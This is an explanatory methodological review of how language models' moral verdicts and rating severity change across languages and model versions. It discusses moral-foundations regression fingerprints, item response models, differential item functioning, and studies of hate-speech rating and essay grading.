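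The theory originally had five foundations. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to show that one of them, fairness, covers two separate concerns, equality and proportionality. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gives short definitions of the resulting six. Care means avoiding emotional and physical damage to others. Equality means equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality means rewarding people according to their merit or contribution. Loyalty means cooperating within one's own group and competing with other groups. Authority means deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions, and purity means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

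Critics dispute both the list of moral foundations and its questionnaire. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) cited Suhler and Churchland, who called the choice of foundations "contrived". *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that existing statistical models of the original questionnaire fit people's answers poorly. The criticism of the list matters more here, because a fingerprint can only rank the considerations on it. If a model started giving less weight to honesty, for example, which is not on the list, the change would be spread over the other weights and the intercept. The criticism of the questionnaire matters less because Li and colleagues used the foundations to label stories and did not give the models the questionnaire.

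The five models rated the stories on these foundations by scoring the narrator's own principles. A story gets +2 for care if care was the main principle guiding the narrator, 0 if care doesn't come up, and −2 if the narrator acted against it.

Li and colleagues separated family authority from institutional authority by having Qwen3-235B classify each story as involving one, the other or both. They entered the authority score in the matching column and a zero in the other. Confucian ethics similarly distinguishes filial piety from loyalty to institutions.

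All five annotating models are also among the 13 judges, so a shared blind spot could affect both the scores and the verdicts. Li and colleagues offer evidence that this isn't a serious problem. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.72 for care to 0.44 for purity. Two of the paper's bilingual authors also scored 20 stories in both languages without seeing the models' scores. They deliberately included many hard cases, and their average was within one point of the models' median for 78 to 93% of the items, depending on the foundation.

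Being within one point is an easy standard on a five-step scale, though. The rank correlation between the human and model scores was 0.65 for care, 0.13 to 0.39 for authority, proportionality, loyalty and purity, and −0.27 for equality. The care scores therefore look fairly trustworthy, and the others much less so, at least on difficult stories. Cheng and Hale (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about Chinese texts in *Beyond English*. They found that language models identified moral foundations reliably but that even the best could miss cultural nuances, so they recommend that people check the results.

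Noisy scores also shrink the weights fitted to them, which could exaggerate care's lead over everything else. Random disagreement among the annotators can explain little of that lead, because the average of five raters has a reliability of about 0.80 when alpha is 0.44, compared with 0.93 when alpha is 0.72. Errors that all five annotators share could distort the weights more.

### Which language moves the verdicts?

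Li and colleagues changed one language at a time and measured how far each model's condemnation rate moved, ignoring the direction. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the rate by 7.16 percentage points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese stories, the averages were 6.88 and 3.34.

The factor of two is less certain than these figures suggest. The condemnation rates in the appendix imply averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. The reasoning language still has the larger effect, but by a factor of 1.6 for the Reddit stories and 3 for the Chinese ones. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong, because a condemnation rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip. When Grok 4 switches to reasoning in Chinese about the English stories, its condemnation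 rate rises by 19 points, but only 12% of its verdicts reportedly flipped.

Ernie also accounts for much of the gap. When Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with translations from Google Translate, eight models averaged 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the story language. Without Ernie, the averages are 4.9 and 2.9.

Changing the story language flipped 18.3% of the Reddit verdicts on average, and changing the reasoning language flipped a similar share, 17.8%. But the flips caused by the story language mostly cancelled out, so the condemnation rate moved less than it did when the reasoning language changed. A shifted threshold would have pushed all the flips in the same direction. The story language therefore seems to affect which narrators a model blames more than how many. This suggests that the model reads the stories differently in each language, weighs considerations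 differently, or gives noisy verdicts.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning language itself changes the verdicts, because models did not always reason in the language they were told to use. When Ernie read the Chinese stories in the original, it never reasoned in English, yet its condemnation rate was 43.6% when the prompt called for English reasoning and 31.5% when it called for Chinese. Reasoning in English therefore can't explain the 12-point difference. Ernie's verdicts may have changed because it was told that it was a native English speaker or because it had to write its final answer in English.

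The reasoning language had a smaller effect among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time. Its effect averaged 5.2 points across the two sets of stories, compared with 3.5 for the story language.

Reasoning was also shorter in Chinese, with about a quarter as many characters as in English. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content, so the real difference is smaller, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that shorter reasoning may have contributed to the leniency. This is a reasonable worry, because in Kaplan's experiments a few hundred tokens of reasoning greatly reduced the effect of harmful training.

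### Severity and priorities

Ernie is the best example of a shifted threshold. On the Reddit stories, its intercept was +0.218 in English throughout and −0.939 in Chinese throughout. These convert to probabilities of 55.4% and 28.1%, close to Ernie's actual condemnation rates of 54.9% and 30.9%. This suggests that the intercept describes a roughly average story and is not an extrapolation.

The intercept fell by 1.16, more than ten times the likely standard error. The weight for care, by far the largest, hardly changed, from −0.76 to −0.80. A loss of decisiveness can't explain this pattern, because it would have shrunk the weight for care as well and could not have turned a positive intercept negative.

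The other models' intercepts moved less, and not always towards leniency. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, became stricter in Chinese. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the nine models' intercepts by 0.36 on average, ignoring direction. It moved the weight for care by 0.12 and the other weights by 0.05 to 0.08.

When comparing two fingerprints from about 850 shared stories, the standard error of the change in a weight is roughly 0.07 to 0.10. Random error of that size would produce an average change of 0.06 to 0.08 even if the reasoning language had no effect. So there is little sign that the language affects the smaller weights, which is good evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion.

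Changing the story language moved the purity weight by 0.12 on the Reddit stories and 0.14 on the Chinese ones, about twice as much as changing the reasoning language did. When everything was in Chinese instead of English, the purity weight on the Reddit stories was more negative in all nine models, by 0.15 on average. Grok's went from −0.07 to −0.32.

In Claude Sonnet 4, purity went from −0.10 to −0.24 while family authority went from +0.19 to +0.16, so the two swap places when ranked by absolute size. This happened in the model that Li and colleagues single out as the most stable. It may not be a real change of priorities, because annotators agreed least about the purity foundation. All nine models also judged the same stories, so their results are not nine independent confirmations. But a consistent shift in one weight deserves attention, and an average rank correlation hides it.

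Li and colleagues base their claim about priorities on such an average, a mean Spearman's ρ of 0.88, with every model above 0.82. The appendix lists 1 − ρ for each model on each set of stories, and these figures average 0.065, so the mean ρ there is about 0.93. The lowest ρ there, 0.83 for Ernie on the Chinese stories, is consistent with the stated minimum, so the two means may cover different comparisons. A ρ of 0.93 is equivalent to about two swaps of neighbouring considerations in the ranking.

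A high ρ is easy to get with these weights because care's weight is near −1, while most of the others are below 0.3 in size, so care keeps its rank however the others change. If the other six considerations were ordered at random, ρ would still average 0.375. But the agreement is not only due to care, since a ρ of 0.93 for all seven means about 0.90 for the other six.

Some of that remaining agreement comes from using the same stories in every condition. If the narrators who defer to their parents are also unusually rude, the weight for family authority will be too high in both languages. Many of the smaller weights are also not much larger than their standard error of about 0.07, so their true order is uncertain even within one language. The rankings are strong evidence that care comes first in both languages, but much weaker evidence about whether loyalty, purity or authority has changed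 places with its neighbours.

### Flips in both directions

If only the threshold had moved, all of a model's flips would go the same way, apart from noise. The table shows this check for the Reddit stories, comparing English throughout with Chinese throughout. The last two columns are calculated from the flip rate and the change in the condemnation rate, and are approximate because some verdicts are missing.

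| Model | Condemned in English | Condemned in Chinese | Flip rate | More lenient in Chinese | Harsher in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 54.9% | 30.9% | 36.5% | 30% | 6% |
| Qwen | 37.1% | 24.1% | 23.4% | 18% | 5% |
| Nemotron | 27.5% | 21.5% | 22.6% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS | 33.0% | 28.8% | 21.0% | 13% | 8% |
| Magistral | 46.3% | 38.5% | 19.7% | 14% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 43.4% | 31.3% | 17.4% | 15% | 3% |
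| Grok | 34.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% | 11% | 6% |
| GLM | 35.3% | 40.9% | 16.2% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude | 42.7% | 44.8% | 15.6% | 7% | 9% |

DeepSeek comes closest to a pure change of threshold, with more than five lenient flips for every harsh one. Ernie's ratio is nearly as high, but Ernie still became harsher on about 50 stories while its condemnation rate fell by 24 points. Claude hardly fits the description. Its condemnation rate rose by only 2.1 points although 15.6% of its verdicts flipped, because the flips in the two directions almost cancelled out.

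Noise could produce some of the contrary flips. Li and colleagues asked each question only once, so they could not measure how often a model's verdict changes by chance. They set the temperature to zero, which is intended to remove randomness, but commercial models can still give different answers at that setting. For noise alone to explain all the contrary flips, however, Ernie would have to change about 12.5% of its verdicts when asked the same questions twice, and Claude about 13.5%. When Huang repeated questions, two other Claude models changed less than 3% of their verdicts.

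Li and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the reasoning language. They compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts from eight models, each pair on the same story in the same language. Of the 2,518 verdicts that flipped, 67.9% moved towards leniency when the model reasoned in Chinese, and the other 808 moved towards condemnation. The models may have moved in opposite directions, so some of those 808 could come from a model like GLM becoming stricter overall. Even so, a general move towards leniency leaves nearly a third of the flips unexplained.

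The same analysis found fewer flips when the reasoning in the two languages had similar content. The flip rate was 14.5% for the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, compared with 19.3% overall. It fell to 2.9% when the final explanations were also among the most similar. The 2.9% figure is weak evidence about the cause, because an explanation of why someone is to blame will differ from an explanation of why they are not.

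### What the models see in the stories

Stable weights don't guarantee that a model interprets a story the same way in both languages. The fingerprints use the five annotators' scores, which stay the same when the judging model reasons in another language. If the judging model interprets a story as involving more loyalty in one language, the regression can't measure that change separately, so it ends up in the intercept, the weights or the unexplained variation.

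The paper's case studies suggest that this happens. In one Reddit story, a woman learns that her brother has a daughter outside his marriage, and she tells their parents. With English throughout, the verdict is that she was wrong because she violated her brother's privacy. With Chinese throughout, the verdict is that she was right because she cared about truth and responsibility in the family. Li and colleagues describe her loyalty score as falling from +2 to −1, since telling the secret counts as a betrayal of the brother in the English answer, while keeping it counts as a betrayal of the family in the Chinese one.

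In another story, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes all the posts about a controversial public figure. The English answer calls this censorship. The Chinese answer defends it and refers to how social media is managed in China, although the story doesn't say where the platform is. In a story where a couple ask their house guests not to shower together, the Chinese answer mentions awkwardness in Chinese family culture. In both cases, the model seems to have assumed a Chinese setting that the story doesn't specify, and so to have read the case differently.

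Li and colleagues describe these examples as "systematic reweighting of moral dimensions", which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that priorities stayed the same. Both could fit the results if the model identifies different kinds of loyalty in the two languages, because its reasons could then change completely while its weighting of moral dimensions did not. But the researchers selected these few examples and changed both languages at once, so the examples can't show how common the problem is or which language causes it.

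A fairly small change in how a model reads the stories could produce the typical shift in the intercept. If the weight for care is −1, reading the average narrator as about a third of a point more caring lowers the intercept by about the same amount, which is close to the average shift of 0.36. For Ernie, whose weight for care is about −0.8, the reading would have to change by about 1.5 points on a scale that runs only from −2 to +2. That seems implausible for an average story, so a higher threshold is the better explanation for Ernie's shift.

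Other studies of language also leave open the possibility that models read a dilemma differently in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models reached different verdicts across languages but mostly reasoned within the same ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common framework in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. This agrees with Li and colleagues at a very general level, but a model can judge by consequences in two languages and still consider different consequences in each.

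*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found a difference of this kind. In one scenario, Claude Opus used about one moral term per response when it reasoned in Japanese and 0.2 when it reasoned in English. It described holding back as accepting defeat in 80% of its Japanese runs, but used the equivalent word in only 3% of its English runs. The researchers compiled their list of moral terms after reading the responses, and speakers of different languages may use such words at different rates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

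Researchers could test directly for a changed reading by asking each judging model to score the stories itself, in every combination of languages, and refitting its fingerprint with those scores. If Claude's contrary flips occurred mainly where its scores had changed, the changed reading would be the likely cause.

### Translation and instructions

Translation could also have changed the stories themselves. Li and colleagues found that annotators' scores for the English and Chinese versions correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones. But only 60% of the Reddit stories scored above 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Li and colleagues argue that a good translation can score poorly on this measure when it uses a local idiom, such as the Chinese "plastic sisters" for "frenemies".

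That is a fair defence of the translations, but a natural translation can still change the story. The prompts told the translating models to adapt cultural details where appropriate. In one English post, the narrator watches YouTube clips about a barbecue smoker. In the Chinese version, the narrator browses Little Red Book, a Chinese social network, so a model would be right to take that story as set in China.

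With Google Translate's translations, condemnations fell by an average of 2.6 points from all-English to all-Chinese, instead of 5.6. The difference between the two drops is not statistically significant, but it is large enough that the choice of translator could account for half the effect.

People's moral judgements also depend on language. Dias Costa (2026) describes research in which people facing a dilemma in their second language were more likely to choose the utilitarian option. Li and colleagues mention this effect as a reason not to assume that every difference between languages is a fault in the model.

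In a small experiment with 30 stories, they also tried asking the models to be consistent. Ernie, Qwen and Claude judged each story under three prompts: an English one, the usual one about being a native Chinese speaker, and one asking them to answer in Chinese without changing their moral standards. Compared with the English prompt, the usual Chinese prompt flipped 50% of Ernie's verdicts, and the request for consistency reduced this to 36.7%. Qwen's flips fell from 28.6% to 25% and Claude's from 11.5% to 7.7%. The relative reductions were 27%, 12% and 33%.

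The percentages imply that the number of stories with flipped verdicts fell from 15 to 11 for Ernie, from eight to seven for Qwen and from three to two for Claude. Li and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and a change of one verdict could easily be noise. The consistency prompt also dropped the line about being a native Chinese speaker, so even Ernie's larger reduction may not be due to the request to keep its standards.

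A model could also follow the request perfectly and still give different verdicts in the two languages. When it reads the story in Chinese, it may assume that the discussion platform is in China, and so apply the same standards to what it treats as a different case.

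## Item response models: separating a rater's strictness from its treatment of particular items

A regression fingerprint depends on scores for what each case contains, and in the comparison of English and Chinese those scores were doubtful for most considerations. Item response models don't need these scores. They estimate how serious each case is, how demanding each question is and how strict each rater is, using only several raters' answers to several questions about many cases. This makes them good at separating general strictness from strictness on particular questions. But the simplest ones place every case on a single scale, so they can miss a change in priorities.

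### From exam questions to strict examiners

Item response models come from educational testing. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the log-odds that a student answers a question correctly:

log-odds = θ − δ

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability and δ (delta) is the question's difficulty. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) A student whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly.

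The two-parameter model gives each question its own discrimination, a:

log-odds = a(θ − δ)

If a is 2, the same student's chance rises to 88%, while the chance of a student one unit below the difficulty falls from 27% to 12%. A question with high discrimination therefore separates stronger students from weaker ones more sharply.

In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended the Rasch model to work marked by examiners, who may be strict or lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply this many-facet Rasch model to language models that rate social media comments for hate speech:

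log(pₖ/pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares two neighbouring responses, such as "strongly agree" (k) and "agree" (k − 1). θ is how hateful the comment is. δ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for "does this call for genocide?" than for "is this disrespectful?" because a comment has to be more hateful to get the same response. α (alpha) is the rater's severity, and τₖ (tau) is the size of the step from response k − 1 to response k.

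Suppose θ is 2, δ is 1, α is 0 and τₖ is 0.5. The log-odds are then 0.5, so a rater choosing between the two responses picks the more hateful one 62% of the time. If α rises to 1, the figure falls to 38%.

The word "severity" is easy to misread here. In an exam, high ratings are good, so a severe examiner gives low marks. In the hate-speech study, high ratings mean more hatred, so a rater with high severity flags fewer comments, which most people would call lenient.

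### How the four changes appear in the formula

If only α changes, the log-odds of an answer move by the same amount for every comment and question. The order of the comments stays the same, so this is a shifted threshold.

To allow for selective strictness, researchers subtract an interaction term, μ (mu), for each combination of rater and question. If μ is 1 for the question about insults and 0 for the others, the rater is more reluctant to call comments insulting but answers the other questions as its severity predicts. Researchers can also add interactions for features of the comments, such as the group they attack. These are closer to the weights in a fingerprint, because they describe how a feature of the case affects the verdict.

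The many-facet Rasch model has no term for decisiveness, since it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that this assumption may be unrealistic, and they multiply the right side of the formula by a discrimination that depends on both the question and the rater. Without such a term, a loss of decisiveness can look like selective strictness. For a comment with a θ of 0, an easy question of difficulty −2 and a hard one of difficulty 2, halving every log-odds moves the easy question from 2 to 1 and the hard one from −2 to −1. The rater then seems to have become stricter on the easy question and more lenient on the hard one.

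As with regression, the answers alone can't distinguish a general change in how a language model reads the comments from a change in α.

### When one question behaves differently

In psychometrics, the study of measuring abilities and attitudes, a question shows differential item functioning when two groups with the same standing on the underlying scale answer it differently. The groups are usually people, such as speakers of two languages, but they can also be two versions of a language model.

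Differential functioning is uniform if the question's difficulty differs between the groups, and non-uniform if its discrimination differs. The table shows both kinds for a yes-or-no question whose difficulty and discrimination are each 1 before an update.

| Hatefulness of the comment (θ) | "Yes" before the update | Uniform: difficulty rises to 2 | Non-uniform: discrimination halves |
|---|---|---|---|
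| −1 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 73% |

The uniform change makes "yes" less likely for every comment. The non-uniform change makes it more likely for the mild comment and less likely for the hateful one. The average over the three comments stays at 50%, so a researcher who only counted "yes" answers would miss the non-uniform change.

A change in a question's difficulty or discrimination counts as differential functioning only if the other questions have not changed in the same way. If every difficulty rises by 1, the threshold has shifted, and if every discrimination halves, the language model has become less decisive.

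*Differential Item Functioning*, a review from November 2026, stresses that a flagged question is not necessarily biased and treats a flag as a reason to inspect the question's content and purpose. A language model might, for instance, understand the word "dehumanize" more narrowly than people do.

### Why anchor items are needed

Suppose that after an update, a language model's log-odds fall by 1 on questions about insults, humiliation and violence, and stay the same on a question about dehumanization. Two explanations predict exactly the same answers. The model's severity may have risen by 1, with an exception for dehumanization (μ = −1), or its severity may be unchanged, with a separate increase in strictness on each of the other three questions (μ = 1).

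Adding any constant c to α and subtracting it from every μ leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the sum α + μ for each question. The answers therefore cannot determine α and μ separately. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes the same problem for two groups of people. If every question may work differently in the two groups, no amount of data can separate those differences from a general difference between the groups.

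Researchers solve this with anchor items, which are questions they have good reason to think work the same way in both groups. Any change on these items must therefore be general. Severity has risen if the question about insults is an anchor, but not if the anchor is the question about dehumanization.

Without a known anchor, researchers often assume that most questions have not shifted. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) builds this assumption into the estimation. In the example, the assumption leads to the explanation with one exception rather than the one with three. Oort's method makes the same assumption about quality-of-life questionnaires, and the assumption fails in the same way in both cases. If an update really did shift most of the questions, the result would look like a shifted threshold with a few exceptions.

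### Nine models rate hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from a comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions.

For the main comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from people's ratings. They then estimated each language model's severity from its ratings of 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

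All nine models had lower severity than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to people at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 was furthest at −1.27. The difference of 1.09 means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability).

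A single severity value for each model did not fully describe how the models differed from people. Of the 90 interactions between the nine models and ten questions, 30 were statistically significant, whereas chance would produce about nine even at a lenient 10% level. All nine models were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" than their general severity predicted. They were mostly less likely than predicted to agree that a comment dehumanized people, called for violence or called for genocide.

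These interactions are relative to each model's own severity, so they partly depend on one another. A model that differed from people only in overusing the label "hate speech" would have a lower overall severity and would then look reluctant on every other item. But the raw answers also show some of this reluctance. 65% of people said a comment telling an immigrant to learn the local language was dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the language models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of each group called it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of the models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol chose these comments because the disagreement was large. They suggest that the models take the most serious questions literally and apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. If so, the interactions reflect a different understanding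 of the questions more than a different tolerance for hatred.

Greater decisiveness could also make the models more reluctant on the hardest questions, since it pushes low probabilities lower. But another analysis suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the formula to the language models' ratings of 5,990 comments, without fixing any parameters at the values for people. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were further apart than on the human scale, but the easier questions were spaced similarly. Greater decisiveness would have spread out both the easier and the harder questions. It also couldn't have changed the order of the questions, yet "hate speech" became easier relative to the others and dehumanization became harder.

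The order of the comments still had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scale. As with rankings of priorities, two scales can correlate highly but differ in ways that matter. Either scale would work for sorting comments from mild to extreme, but using them to remove every comment that counts as "hate speech" would give different results.

Interactions with the targeted group were more widespread, and 82 of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 groups were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than people's ratings of the same comments predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less ready to flag than predicted, and the less capable ones more ready. A measure of overall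 severity would hide these differences, but they don't show that the bias is in the models rather than in people. The scale comes from human raters, so if they tended to miss hatred of Muslims, an unbiased model would show the same interaction. With nearly 6,000 comments, even small differences can be significant.

Severity also depended on how Sachdeva and Boudol presented the questions. They reversed the order of most of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment came near the end. This made most models flag less, although only the four least capable ones changed significantly: Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of choosing a more hateful response fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax and 1.84 for GPT-OSS. For GPT-OSS, this corresponds to a rise in severity of 0.61, more than half the gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama. The reversed prompt also left out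 an example from the question about dehumanization, which may have contributed to the change. Comparisons between two versions of a model should therefore keep the question order fixed too.

"Strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than "agree", but the estimated step parameters, τ, were out of order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. This problem did not show up in ordinary agreement statistics. On violence, for example, the language models agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. For these three questions, a yes-or-no answer would probably be safer than five levels of agreement. Sachdeva and Boudol also asked each model about each comment only once, so they have no direct estimate of how much an unchanged model's severity varies.

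### Must every question discriminate equally?

The many-facet Rasch model assumes that every question has the same discrimination. Its supporters regard this as a requirement for measurement, not a convenient simplification.

When questions discriminate equally, comparisons between them don't depend on who answers. For any student, the log-odds on one question minus the log-odds on another is (θ − δ₁) − (θ − δ₂) = δ₂ − δ₁, so the student's ability cancels. Comparisons between students likewise don't depend on the question. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, and *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* derives the formula from it. In *The Two Category Model*, Douglas and Wright (1986) argue that only Rasch models provide it.

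Andrich (1998) points out that if discriminations differ, even the order of difficulty can depend on the students. Suppose question A has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and question B has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 3. B is harder for a student with an ability of 0, who has an 18% chance of success on B compared with 50% on A, but easier for a student with an ability of 2, who has a 99% chance on B compared with 88% on A. Supporters of the Rasch model would revise or remove such questions instead of adding parameters.

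Existing safety tests don't meet the requirement of equal discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 language models to eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The models take the place of students, and a "correct" answer is one that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. Within each benchmark, the items' estimated discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

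Two other criteria, AIC and BIC, gave conflicting results. Both reward a formula for fitting the data and penalise it for every extra number it estimates, but BIC's penalty is larger. Unequal discriminations scored better on AIC for all eight benchmarks, while the Rasch model scored better on BIC for seven. For example, on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, freeing the 520 discriminations improved the likelihood-ratio statistic by about 2,045, far more than the 520 or so expected by chance. That gain exceeds AIC's total penalty of 1,040 (2 per discrimination) but not BIC's of roughly 2,670 (about 5.1 per discrimination). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore attribute BIC's results to its larger penalty and not to any evidence that the discriminations are equal. That seems right, but the penalty also reflects a real difficulty, because about 170 language models are too few to estimate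 hundreds of discriminations well.

If an audit wrongly assumes that all questions have equal discrimination, a shifted threshold can look like selective strictness. When a language model's severity rises by 1, its log-odds fall by 2 on a question with a discrimination of 2, but only by 0.5 on a question with a discrimination of 0.5. In a Rasch analysis, which assumes equal discrimination, the model would appear to have become especially reluctant on the first question. A claim about selective strictness is safer if it also holds when discrimination is allowed to vary between questions.

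### Translated questions

Comparisons between languages face the same problem, because translation can change both a question's difficulty and its discrimination. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by having about 100 relatively small language models answer maths problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven.

Question difficulty transferred moderately well between languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5 for both sets. For discrimination, the average was only about 0.1, so a question that separated strong models from weak ones in English often failed to do so in another language. Dhar and colleagues refitted the discriminations on separate halves of the models and found strong agreement within each language, so estimation error probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

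Dhar and colleagues looked for individual questions whose difficulty had shifted relative to English. As anchors, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. After allowing for the general difference between languages, 48% of the other maths problems and 32% of the other general-knowledge questions still shifted significantly. For a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the average shift over all the tested questions would change that chance by about 22 percentage points. They could not run the same test for discrimination, because no group of questions had discriminations stable enough to serve as anchors.

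These questions have correct answers, so the shifts show how much translation alone can change difficulty, without any difference in moral values. Difficulty was also more consistent for science questions than for subjects such as the humanities and business, which moral dilemmas probably resemble more closely. If a language model seems stricter in Chinese on half the cases in a moral test, the translation is a plausible cause. A researcher who wants to call the difference a shifted threshold needs to show that it also appears on cases known to work the same way in both languages.

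### Essay graders and version updates

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured what happens to severity when a company updates a model. Twelve language models each graded 977 Portuguese school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

On the Portuguese essays, the models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). All twelve models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of marks, so it doesn't measure severity. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

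The models disagreed about which essays deserved better marks almost as much as they differed in severity. Severity accounted for 16.7% of the total variation in marks, and disagreement about particular essays, after allowing for severity, accounted for 14.3%. Variation between repeated gradings by the same model accounted for another 7.8%.

All five updates that Sunkavalli tested changed the severity by more than chance could explain:

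| Update | Change in average mark | Correlation with human marks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so an earlier trend doesn't predict the effect of a new version. Its correlations with human scores stayed steady, which suggests that the updates mainly changed its severity. This isn't proof, because two versions can agree equally well with people and still rank the essays differently.

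Quadratically weighted kappa, a common agreement statistic, clearly changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would drift "silently", without affecting it. Unlike a correlation, kappa falls when one grader is consistently harsher, so a change in kappa is not evidence of new priorities. Comparing average marks on the same essays measures severity more directly. With 20 essays, this comparison would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but it would have needed about 100 to detect the 19-point change in Claude Opus.

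A single severity parameter also assumes that a grader is equally harsh on good and bad essays. The models appeared to violate this assumption on the Portuguese essays, averaging 62 points above the human mark on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest. Part of this pattern arises because some of the essays with the lowest human marks got them by chance, so any second grader will tend to mark them higher. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli sorted English essays by one human grader's marks and compared the models with a second human grader. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, but their severity was constant on the third, and they stretched the scale on the fourth.

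Graders can also show a halo effect, in which their general impression of an essay influences their marks on separate criteria such as grammar and argument. This makes selective changes harder to detect, because a change in how a grader judges grammar can also affect the other marks. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the language models had a stronger halo than trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When models and people graded the same English essays on the same criteria, no model had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human graders. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not preregistered. When the models graded each criterion in a separate request, the typical halo fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16.

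Severity estimates also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese marking guide, the models kept nearly the same order from lenient to strict (Kendall's τ = 0.89). In English, rewording changed the order much more (τ = 0.56). A severity estimate therefore applies only to the test and prompt used to obtain it.

### When one scale is not enough

All these formulas give each case a single θ, which is sufficient only if every rater weighs the considerations in the same proportions. If two versions of a language model both give harm twice the weight of disloyalty, they order the cases the same way and can differ only in threshold and decisiveness.

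In the earlier example, the original model rates the harmful act as worse than the disloyal one, and the model with swapped weights does the reverse. A single-scale formula fitted to both models would give the two acts the same severity, midway between the models' ratings. The reversal of priorities would appear only as error on those two acts.

Researchers can look for such patterns in the errors. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and by 17 small language models. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. The sizes of the remaining errors were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09 across the summaries and the four aspects rated. The language models' errors were concentrated in ratings of faithfulness to the source, and people's errors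 in ratings of coherence. This shows that a single measure of quality leaves out something that differs between the groups. But large errors can also come from disagreement within a group, so they are a reason to investigate priorities further, not a measure of them.

A multidimensional item response model gives each case several positions instead of one. With two dimensions, the formula is:

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

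If θ₁ and θ₂ are a case's positions on harm and disloyalty, then a₁ and a₂ are the rater's weights and d is the intercept. This is the logistic regression used to compute a fingerprint, except that the analysis has to estimate each case's positions as well as the rater's weights.

The formula assumes that the dimensions are compensatory. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, two abilities are compensatory if strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. In a moral test, a language model could similarly condemn a harmless act if it was disloyal enough. A model that condemned acts only when they were both harmful and intentional would need a non-compensatory formula.

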